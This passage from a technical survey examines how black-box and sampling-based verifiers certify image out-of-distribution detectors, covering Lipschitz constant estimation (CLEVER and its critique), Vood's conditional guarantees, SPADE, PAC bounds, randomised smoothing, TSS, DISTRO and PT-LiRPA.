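The curve makes the search simpler because the verifier keeps a single ordered list of intervals and refines the one with the weakest bound. It needs neither intersecting cones nor searches within searches. *Index Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional Global Optimization Problems* (2011) notes that real programs use a finite approximation to the curve. The approximation passes near every point but not through all of them, so a sound verifier must also subtract $L$ times the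 largest distance from any point to the approximation.

Lera and Sergeyev's 2015 algorithm does not require the Hölder constant. At each step, it refines every interval that would have the weakest bound for some value of the constant between zero and infinity. This can locate low scores efficiently, but it cannot produce a certificate by itself. Without an upper limit on the constant, the score could always dip lower between queries.

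### Parameters, margins and network size

The number of parameters has the greatest effect on the number of queries, whichever search a verifier uses. The next table counts the cells in an even grid. Every parameter again has a total range of 20 degrees and $L = 0.02$ per degree, and distance is the largest change in any one parameter.

| Parameters | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
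| 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 64 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 64 million |
| 10 | about 1 million | about $10^{13}$ |
| 3,072 | more than $10^{1849}$ | more than $10^{3996}$ |

Rotation has one parameter, and a combination of rotation, brightness and contrast has three. The camera movements that Durand and colleagues study have up to six, three for position and three for orientation. If each query takes 10 milliseconds, searching six parameters takes 41 seconds at the larger margin but more than a week at the smaller one. An adaptive search would usually be faster, but inputs with scores close to the threshold would still take a long time.

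For image transformations such as rotation, querying also avoids the looseness that comes from enclosing each pixel's value between linear bounds. A black-box verifier rotates the image, applies any interpolation or preprocessing, and scores the result, so the only looseness comes from the gaps between queries.

These query counts do not depend directly on the number of layers or neurons. Ruan and colleagues emphasise that the complexity of their method depends on how many input values change, whereas a verifier that branches on ReLUs may have to consider every combination of unstable neurons. This is why they could apply the same search to networks with 5 and 19 layers. A larger network still takes longer to answer each query, but doubling the time per query only doubles the total. Depth matters more if it makes the score steeper, because doubling $L$ doubles the number of cells along every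 parameter. This multiplies the number of queries by eight with three parameters and by 64 with six.

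## Estimating the Lipschitz constant, and what Vood's guarantee rests on

Every search described so far needs a number $L$ at least as large as the score's true Lipschitz constant. If $L$ is too small, the verifier can certify a detector that fails, while an unnecessarily large $L$ wastes queries. An engineer who has the network's weights can calculate an upper bound on the constant, though it may be far too large. A black-box verifier has to estimate the constant from queries.

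### Extrapolating from the steepest samples

The best-known estimator is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed for classifiers and introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Let $g(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$ in a ball around the image $x_0$. The label cannot switch to that other class within a distance of $g(x_0)/L$ from $x_0$. For a detector, $g$ would be the score minus the threshold.

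On a smooth function, $L$ equals the size of the steepest gradient in the ball, so CLEVER looks for that gradient:

1. It draws 1,024 random images from the ball, computes the size of the gradient at each, and keeps the largest.
2. It repeats this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as $L$.

The third step relies on a theorem from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. If the suitably rescaled maximum of a growing batch settles into any limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper endpoint:

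$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad \text{for } y \ge a.$$

Here $a$ is the endpoint, $b$ sets the scale and $c$ sets the shape. Suppose a score's slopes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02 per degree, and each batch has nine samples. The average maximum is 0.018, which is 10% too low. A fit to many such maxima can recover an endpoint near 0.02, because it uses how they cluster below that value.

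Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and for close to 100% of images it did not reject the reverse Weibull. But the test covers only the maxima they observed. A network can have a small, much steeper region that all 512,000 samples miss, and the observed maxima may still fit the curve well.

Almost all uniform samples from a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, Weng and colleagues sampled from a ball of radius 5. Under Euclidean distance, practically every sample lies more than 4.9 from the original image, because the ball of radius 4.9 contains only about $10^{-27}$ of the volume. An attack on their convolutional network changed the label at an average distance of 0.188, so the sampled gradients provide little direct information about the region where the attack succeeds.

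The next table compares the scores with the average Euclidean distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, when targeting the second most likely class. The scores are also averages in Euclidean distance. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds. The last column uses an older estimator (Wood and Zhang, 1996), which applies extreme value theory to slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients.

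| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score | Slope-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 | above 5 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | above 5 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |

In two of the four rows, the average CLEVER score is higher than the average distance found by the attack, so the score was too high for at least some images. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, it was too high for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it was too high for at most 4%. Under $\ell_\infty$, no score on the three ImageNet networks exceeded the attack's distance, but on Inception-v3 the average scores were only about a tenth of those distances.

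The slope-based scores are far worse because the slope between two points reflects only the part of the gradient that lies along the line between them. In 3,072 dimensions, the part along a random line is typically about 1/55 of the gradient's length, so the estimate of $L$ is much too small. A black-box verifier could avoid this by changing one pixel value at a time to approximate the full gradient, but that takes 3,073 queries per gradient, or about 1.6 billion for CLEVER's 512,000 samples. A rotation involves only one direction, so two nearby queries are enough to measure a slope. Estimation is therefore much more promising for natural transformations such as rotation than for pixel noise.

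### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a counterexample. Take a network $g$ that is very sensitive to small changes, and round every pixel value before the network receives it:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

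With $c = 255$, the rounding is about as fine as the usual brightness levels, so it barely affects the network's outputs. But $h$ is a step function, flat except at its jumps. CLEVER therefore measures a gradient of zero at every random sample, which implies that the function is constant. The attacker's images still work because they only have to cross a few of the jumps.

A staircase function is not Lipschitz continuous, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated conditions. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly all land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero. He also pointed out that rounding can have the same effect, because a sigmoid unit can saturate so far that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER then returns a high score without any warning.

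Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They use logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax or sigmoid. For a staircase at the input, they use an attack technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which sends the image through the staircase as usual but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing the gradient. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that hide gradients, and these no longer produced falsely high scores. For the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the colour depth reduced to three bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

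This answers the objection when the engineer knows that the staircase exists and can bypass it, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't help with a steep ramp hidden inside the network or turn the estimate into a bound. The paper also extends CLEVER to curvature, but it still estimates the largest value by sampling, so the same problem remains.

Weng and colleagues stress that CLEVER is a white-box tool and is not intended to estimate gradients from small differences in the output. Their reply therefore does not answer the criticism for a black-box verifier, which can estimate gradients only from those differences.

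### Upper bounds from the weights

The simplest white-box calculation avoids sampling by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. Under Euclidean distance, an affine layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's is 1. The product is always an upper bound on the network's constant, but Weng and colleagues note that it is often very loose. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million, even if no two inputs have the distance between them doubled by every layer.

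The earlier two-neuron network, $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, shows how large the error can be. Each of its two layers has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, but the true constant is 0 because the output is always 0. A local calculation gives a tighter bound of 1, because the slope of each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the slope of the output therefore lies between −1 and 1. For positive $x$, both ReLU slopes are exactly 1 and the bound falls to 0. This is bound propagation applied to slopes instead of outputs, and it also tightens when the verifier splits the input range.

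For natural transformations, an engineer can combine a white-box constant with a black-box search. If one degree of rotation moves the image by at most 1 in Euclidean distance, and the score changes by at most 10 per unit of that distance, then $L = 10$ per degree is valid. This is 500 times the 0.02 in the earlier example, so an even grid needs 2,000 queries instead of four. At 10 milliseconds each, the queries take 20 seconds and give a sound certificate. But with three parameters whose constants are all this loose, the grid needs 8 billion queries, which take more than two years.

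### Vood's three premises

Vood works without access to the weights. Zhang et al. prove that most OOD scores are Lipschitz continuous under natural transformations, estimate the constant with extreme value theory, and include a dynamically estimated safety factor. Vood then searches for the worst score along a space-filling curve. Chi Zhang, the first author of the Vood and DeepAgn papers, also covers pixel noise in a doctoral thesis, *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees* (Zhang, 2024). Its abstract links extreme value theory with noise, and the space-filling search with functional perturbations such as rotation.

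The article presents these as "provable guarantees". A correct certificate depends on three premises:

1. The score is Lipschitz continuous in the parameters of the transformation.
2. The estimated constant, with its safety factor, is at least as large as the true constant.
3. The search continues until its bounds settle the property.

If all three are true, the certificate is correct. The first two are assumptions about the particular detector and the software around it, so they need checking in each case.

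### Is the score Lipschitz continuous?

The angle determines the image, the image determines the logits or features, and these determine the score. If each step is Lipschitz continuous, so is the whole chain. Common network layers are Lipschitz continuous. The energy score never changes by more than the largest change in any logit. The Mahalanobis score is quadratic in the features, so it is Lipschitz continuous as long as the features stay within a finite range. In an ordinary network they do, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A nearest-neighbour detector's score is also Lipschitz continuous, because moving the features by some distance changes the distance to the $k$-th neighbour by no more than that.

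ODIN does not qualify in general, because of its sign step. If the gradient for one pixel changes sign at 3 degrees, that pixel's value jumps by $2\eta$ there, however small the change in angle. ODIN takes the gradient for the predicted class, so many pixels can jump together when the prediction changes. The claim in the Vood abstract covers only "most" detection functions, so a user has to know whether a particular detector is an exception.

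The image software can break the first premise even when the detector satisfies it. Bilinear interpolation computes each pixel of the rotated image as a weighted average of four neighbours, and the weights change continuously with the angle. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel instead. A corner pixel of a 32 × 32 image travels more than seven pixel widths as the image rotates from −10 to 10 degrees, so its value can jump several times under nearest-neighbour interpolation.

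The score is then a step function of the angle, as in Goodfellow's example. Slopes over very short intervals are almost always zero, so a verifier that relies on them would estimate $L$ as nearly zero and certify the whole range after one query. Longer intervals do not solve the problem, because no finite $L$ bounds the slope across a jump. If the score drops by 0.1 at a jump, two queries on either side of it give a slope of 0.1 per degree when they are one degree apart and 10 per degree when they are 0.01 degrees apart.

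For nearest-neighbour interpolation, it is better to score every possible rotated image than to rely on a Lipschitz constant. Rotations from −10 to 10 degrees turn a 32 × 32 image into at most a few thousand different images, and a verifier can use the interpolation rule to calculate the angles at which the image changes. Scoring all of these images gives an exact result and requires no information about the network beyond its scores. For bilinear interpolation, rounding to whole brightness levels also creates jumps, but these are at most one level per pixel and usually affect the score much less.

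### Is the estimate large enough?

Queries can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant $L$ is too small, but not that it is large enough. $L$ is too small if two scores differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their parameters. Finding no such pair does not confirm $L$, because the true constant is the steepest slope over the whole range, including the parts that nobody has sampled. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that, without sampling every point, statisticians can construct a lower confidence bound on the constant but cannot estimate an upper bound.

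The photograph in the earlier example scores at least 0.80 at all 21 whole-degree angles but only 0.10 at 3.5 degrees. Suppose the largest difference between neighbouring scores is 0.01. The steepest observed slope is then 0.01 per degree, and a safety factor of 2 raises the estimate to 0.02. This gives a lower bound of at least 0.79 between any two neighbouring queries, so the verifier wrongly certifies the ID property at a threshold of 0.70. The safety factor would have had to be at least 140, because the true slope near the dip is at least 1.4 per degree.

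Random sampling usually finds a dip this wide. If the steep region covers a fraction $q$ of the parameter range, $n$ independent slope measurements all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a region one degree wide in a range of 20 degrees, 1,000 measurements are practically certain to find it, but they miss a region 0.01 degrees wide 61% of the time. A region of the same relative width is harder to find when a transformation has more parameters. With three parameters, a region that covers 5% of each parameter's range occupies only 0.0125% of the total volume, and 1,000 measurements miss it 88% of the time.

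These probabilities would become a guarantee if someone knew the smallest possible $q$, but that is another fact about the unknown detector. Results on slope estimation run into the same difficulty:

- *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) chooses the constant from a fixed grid of values instead of using the steepest observed slope directly. This estimate becomes large enough after finitely many random queries, but a verifier cannot observe when that happens.
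- The optimiser in *Every Call is Precious* (2025) raises a working value as it searches. Its error bound counts queries from the point at which this value exceeds the true constant, which the user doesn't know either.
- *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses a slope-based rule whose estimates converge to the true constant as the number of samples grows. No estimate from a finite sample is an upper bound.

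*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) does give an explicit failure probability, under a further assumption about the function. With $n$ random samples and $d$ inputs, the chance that no pair of samples gives a slope within a tolerance $\delta$ of the true constant is at most

$$3\exp\left(-n\,\kappa\,\delta^{2d-1}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ depends on $d$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the factor $\delta^{2d-1}$ is 0.1 with one input and 0.00001 with three. This again favours transformations with few parameters, although the assumption still needs support from outside the sample.

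*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses the largest gradient at known images as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For three of six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, attacked images raised this bound, in one case from 634 to 658. A safety factor of 1.1 would have covered that increase, but both numbers are lower bounds, so the true constant could be much higher.

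DeepAgn's safety factor shows the difficulty in a working verifier. Zhang and colleagues set the constant to

$$K = \eta \max_j \left|\frac{w(y_j)-w(y_{j-1})}{y_j-y_{j-1}}\right|, \qquad \eta > 1,$$

where $w$ is the network's output and the $y_j$ are the queried points. They claim that $K$ exceeds the true constant in the limit of infinitely many queries. This would follow if the queries eventually covered the whole range densely, but a search stops after finitely many. It also chooses its queries using $K$. If $K$ is too small, the search may dismiss the interval that contains the steepest part, and then it never takes the measurement that would correct $K$.

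In the ablation test mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues got a false safe radius with $K = 0.1$ and correct ones with $K$ at 1 or more. They identified the sufficient values by comparing results, but a user with a new detector and no known answer would have to choose $K$ without that comparison.

### What "provable" means here

The third premise is the least problematic. The earlier results show that a Lipschitz search converges if the constant is valid and the program also accounts for the finite approximation to the curve. But convergence is not evidence that the constant is valid, because the search stops when its upper and lower bounds are close enough, and a constant that is too small brings them together sooner.

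Vood's guarantee is therefore conditional. The certificate provably follows from the premises, but an estimate from samples cannot prove the second premise. Vood could certify a false property, so it is not sound under the definition used here. The safety factor makes this less likely, but the probability remains unknown. Bachoc and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the user knows a valid constant.

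*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow that CLEVER has "a soundness problem" because it only approximates the lower bound statistically. Wenjie Ruan, Vood's corresponding author, co-wrote the survey. The criticism also applies to Vood, which estimates its constant with the same branch of statistics. It is weaker for a rotation than for a 3,072-dimensional ball, because a rotation has a single parameter, which samples can cover densely.

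A verdict that a detector is safe is less reliable than a counterexample because it depends on the estimated Lipschitz constant. A counterexample is valid whatever the constant is, and anyone can check it by repeating the query. An engineer who needs the safety verdict to be sound can replace the estimate with a constant computed from the weights, or use a detector designed to have a small known constant.

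### SPADE: a detector that depends on the same constant

The problem also arises when the guarantee is part of the detector. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, present SPADE, which rejects an image if its features lie too far from the training images of the predicted class. They set the permitted distance $r$ by applying extreme value theory to the largest distances among training images. CLEVER and Vood use the theory to estimate the Lipschitz constant, which SPADE does not.

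Suppose an attacker changes a training image of a cat by $\varepsilon$ so that the classifier labels it "dog". SPADE accepts the result only if its features are within $r$ of a stored dog image. If cat and dog images have features at least $D$ apart, the attack must have moved the features by at least $D - r$. A change of $\varepsilon$ in the pixels moves the features by at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute them. A successful attack therefore needs

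$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{D-r}{K}.$$

With $D = 0.9$, $r = 0.4$ and $K = 10$, any attack smaller than 0.05 either fails or triggers a rejection. With $K = 1{,}000$, the limit falls to 0.0005, which is less than one brightness level in a single pixel. Atienza and colleagues call this dependence on $K$ the method's main limitation. They also prove a version that uses a local constant around each training image, which can be much smaller than $K$. If an engineer underestimates that constant from samples, the calculated limit will overstate the detector's protection.

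The theorem holds with a stated probability, because $D$ comes from a statistical model of the distances between random images of two classes, but an attacker can look for a pair that is unusually close. The theorem also does not show that SPADE accepts harmless changes to ID images, so it does not establish the ID property.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Atienza and colleagues attacked training images with changes of 0.001 to 0.004. SPADE's average AUC was 0.861, barely above the 0.858 of a plain nearest-neighbour detector. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked images, SPADE also rejected 54% of the genuine ones.

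## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A verifier that queries a detector at random can attach a probability to its result without knowing a Lipschitz constant. Three such certificates, each with 99.9% confidence, might read:

- At most 0.07% of the rotations of this image change the detector's decision.
- No pixel change with a Euclidean length below 0.58 alters the decision of a noise-averaged version of the detector.
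- The detector misjudges at most 4% of the images from this source.

These statements are easy to confuse, but only the one about the noise-averaged detector covers an attacker who chooses the change.

### The share of a perturbation set that fails

Suppose a share $p$ of the perturbation set changes the decision, and the verifier draws $N$ members of the set independently at random. It sees no failure with probability $(1-p)^N$. This probability is below $\delta$ whenever $p$ exceeds $1 - \delta^{1/N}$. After $N$ samples without a failure, the verifier can therefore report

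$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/N},$$

and if the true share is larger than this limit, it will make the false report in less than a fraction $\delta$ of runs. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.07%.

The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the steepness of the score, so the method works on very large models. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) apply sampling to YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images. They estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for inputs of 640 × 640 pixels. They call the guarantee from sampling "probably approximately correct" (PAC) because it holds with a stated confidence and allows a small share of failures. The tools PROVERO and DeepPAC also give PAC guarantees.

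A single failure among the samples is a counterexample, so it rules out a worst-case certificate, but it only weakens a PAC certificate. With one failure in 10,000 samples instead of none, the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 0.07% to 0.09%.

An attacker can search for the perturbations that a probabilistic guarantee leaves uncovered. Suppose a detector's score on a CIFAR-10 image changes by a weighted sum of the changes in pixel values, where every weight has magnitude $a$. Under uniform random noise from an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score has a standard deviation of $a\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, where $d = 3{,}072$ is the number of pixel values. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can lower the score by as much as $a\epsilon d$, which is $\sqrt{3d} = 96$ standard deviations.

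If the threshold lies five standard deviations below the original score, about one random image in 3.5 million fails, so 10,000 samples will almost certainly include none. The bound on the share of failing images is correct, but an attacker can still cross the threshold with about 5% of the permitted change by moving every pixel value in the direction that lowers the score.

The bound suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, better than attacks. Even for random noise, the verifier must sample from the noise that occurs in use, because the share of samples that fail depends on the noise distribution.

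### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the model so that random samples can support a worst-case certificate. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, lets the model decide on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the model gives this answer with probability at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

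$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a lower bound of 0.99 on $p$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance $r$ moves its cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how many answers can change. In the worst case, the model's decision boundary is a plane at right angles to the move. The probability of the original answer then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which equals one half at $r = R$.

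The original model need not be Lipschitz continuous, because averaging its score over the noise produces a score that is. If the original score lies between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of Euclidean distance, which is 3.2 for $\sigma = 0.25$. A narrow dip in the original score that would invalidate an estimated Lipschitz constant has little effect on the average. An OOD detector is a classifier with two answers, "accept" and "flag", so an engineer can smooth its decisions whatever score it uses, including ODIN's, which has jumps and so is not Lipschitz continuous.

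The risk of error comes from estimating $p$. If all $N$ noisy copies get the same answer, the lower bound on $p$ is $\delta^{1/N}$, by the same argument as before. With 10,000 copies and $\delta = 0.001$, the radius can't exceed $3.2\sigma$. Using 100,000 copies raises this limit only to $3.8\sigma$.

Liu and colleagues stress that the certificate covers the smoothed model, not the original. In the example, the original may give a different answer on up to 1% of the noisy copies, and an attacker could find one of those copies. The engineer must therefore deploy the smoothed version, which needs many queries for each input and should abstain when the vote is close. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. A Euclidean radius of 0.58, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by only 2.7 brightness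 levels.

### Smoothing over image transformations

Rotating or brightening an image usually moves it much further than such a radius. In 2021, Li, Weber and colleagues, in *TSS*, dealt with this by adding noise to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels, where possible. Their method requires that a chosen change followed by a random one equals a single change with another parameter:

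$$T_\beta(T_\alpha(x)) = T_{\gamma}(x),$$

where $\gamma$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gaussian blur meets this condition, because the squared radii of two successive blurs add up. So do brightness, contrast and whole-pixel shifts with suitable padding. An attacker's choice of parameter then only moves the noise distribution, and the overlap argument applies again.

The noise can also be chosen to suit the transformation. Blur only goes in one direction, so exponential noise works better than Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 1 and $p = 0.99$, exponential noise certifies parameter changes up to 3.9, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

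Rotation fails the condition because, with interpolation, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees does not produce exactly the same image as rotating it once by 30. TSS therefore smooths the pixels with Gaussian noise and computes a certified radius around the image at each of a set of angles. It then bounds the distance from any other rotated image in the range to the nearest of these. If every radius exceeds this bound, the certificate covers the whole range of angles. Computing the bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the image transformation, but not for the network.

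For CIFAR-10, a typical calculation uses 556 angles and checks 200 points in each gap between them. Checking these points requires no network queries, and the calculation takes less than two seconds per image. The smoothed predictions, however, use up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, so one image can take more than 5.5 million queries. TSS reduces this number by moving to the next angle as soon as the current angle's radius is large enough, and by stopping at the first angle that fails.

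Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attack columns show the lowest accuracy found.

| Transformation | Data | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 |
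| | ImageNet | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 21.4 |
| | ImageNet | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| | ImageNet | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The brightness results are strong, but on ImageNet the ordinary classifier did about as well as TSS under rotation attacks and better under scaling attacks. Li and colleagues explain that rotation and scaling are weak attacks on ImageNet, while certification lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

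A certificate usually took less than 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. The white-box method DeepG, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certified 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. At 10 degrees DeepG came much closer to TSS, certifying 62.5% of images compared with 70.6%. DeepG's certificates have no failure probability and need no noise at run time.

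### Smoothing for out-of-distribution detection

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, applied smoothing to the MSP score. Let $p$ be the largest class probability after averaging over the noise. If $p$ exceeds one half, they use the Lipschitz constant of the average to show that the confidence stays below

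$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for every change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The theorem applies to any classifier, but the bound is loose. At $p = 0.6$ it is 0.80, and above about $p = 0.66$ it exceeds 1, which no probability can do anyway.

Their guaranteed AUC for Euclidean changes also differs from the measure used for GOOD and ProoD. They replace the scores of both ID and OOD images with this bound, and the radius varies from image to image. Images with $p \le 1/2$ get a score of 0, although an attack could raise their confidence. The result is therefore not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. ATOM, a detector trained on attacked images, scored 0.972 on this measure, yet none of its ID predictions could be certified because slight changes trigger its OOD output.

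The flat-boundary argument gives a bound that holds at a fixed distance. For example, if an OOD image has an averaged confidence of 0.3 and $\sigma = 0.12$, the averaged confidence can't exceed $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.3) + 1) \approx 0.68$ within a distance of 0.12 from the image. With an allowance for sampling error, such bounds could be used to calculate a guaranteed AUC in the usual sense.

The same work introduces DISTRO, which adds a denoiser to ProoD. Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, which limits what smoothing can certify. DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise. It uses only one denoising step because repeated steps could add content that was not in the original image. The cleaned image goes to the classifier, while ProoD's certified discriminator still processes the original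 image.

DISTRO correctly classified 95.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With $\sigma = 0.12$, Franco and colleagues certified the correct label for 82.8% of test images, compared with 33.9% for ProoD, though they counted an image as certified at any radius above zero. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. Certifying a test set of 10,000 images therefore takes 100 million passes through the denoiser and the classifier.

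For OOD detection, the comparison with ProoD uses $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.01 and averages over several OOD datasets. The guaranteed AUC is the usual one from IBP. The lower half of the table shows a second experiment, in which Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with the same architecture and OOD training images.

| ID data | Detector | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
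| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| | DISTRO | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 0.909 | 0.438 | 0.377 |
| | DISTRO | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | ProoD | 0.969 | 0.646 | 0.634 |
| | DISTRO | 0.968 | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | ProoD | 0.895 | 0.492 | 0.377 |
| | DISTRO | 0.889 | 0.519 | 0.297 |

The denoiser improved the results under attack but not the guarantee, which still depends on the discriminator. After retraining, the gain under attack was much smaller and the guaranteed AUC was lower than ProoD's. Some of the apparent gain may also come from the attack being weaker. Franco and colleagues note that the randomness in diffusion makes standard gradient attacks much less effective.

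### Error rates over a data distribution

A developer may want to know how often a detector will be wrong on new images, rather than what happens around one image. If it makes errors on a share $\hat\varepsilon$ of $N$ independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error rate on that source:

$$\varepsilon \le \hat\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images, an observed error rate of 2% and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is 3.9%. No assumption about the detector is necessary, but the test images must be independent and come from the source that the detector will meet in use. Ten thousand consecutive video frames from one drive do not qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

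This assumption is awkward for OOD detection because the training source, by definition, does not represent OOD images. Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, acknowledge this difficulty and use compressed features instead of pixels. Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each image as a probability distribution over a few latent variables. The detector applies conformal constraints to these variables to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

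Conformal methods use the ranks of held-out examples to limit the probability of an error. For instance, if a detector uses the 50th lowest score among 999 held-out ID images as its threshold, it will reject a new ID image from the same source with probability at most 5%.

Prashant and Easwaran then sample the latent distribution and count how often the samples violate the constraints. They use this count to derive a bound $\varepsilon$ on the detection error for unfamiliar inputs, which holds with a confidence $1-\delta$ that the user chooses. They checked the guarantee on data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The bound is useful on a real road only if the sampled latent variables represent what the vehicle encounters there, and simulator tests cannot establish this.

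An error rate is an average, like the Hellinger bound from Weber and colleagues, so a detector with a true error rate of 1% could fail on every photograph of one rare object. If an attacker alters the images, the distribution changes and the bound on the error rate no longer applies.

### Sampling inside a white-box verifier

White-box verifiers that use linear relaxation need limits on each hidden neuron's value, and sampling can also tighten these limits. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which estimates the limits from inputs drawn at random from the perturbation set. It records the lowest and highest value at each neuron, adds a safety margin, and then runs the usual relaxation.

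In an example network with two inputs, PT-LiRPA gives a tighter output range than IBP or CROWN. The true output lies between −33.0 and 18.9. IBP gives the range [−56, 32], CROWN gives [−42, 24.3], and PT-LiRPA gives [−34.9, 24.3].

On larger networks, Marzari and colleagues compared the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that each method certified, averaged over ten images per network. PT-LiRPA's radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's. It was also larger than randomised smoothing's on six of seven networks, by a factor of up to 2.26, though smoothing certifies a different model. The exception was a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where smoothing certified a radius of 0.0063 and PT-LiRPA certified 0.0047.

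They also added the method to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions, with 350,000 samples:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Reported safe with PT-LiRPA | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 15 | 15 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, bias field | 72 | 69 | 71 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
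| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

The sound verifier left all eight of the extra cases undecided, so its results do not confirm these verdicts. Their value depends on the stated confidence of at least 99%.

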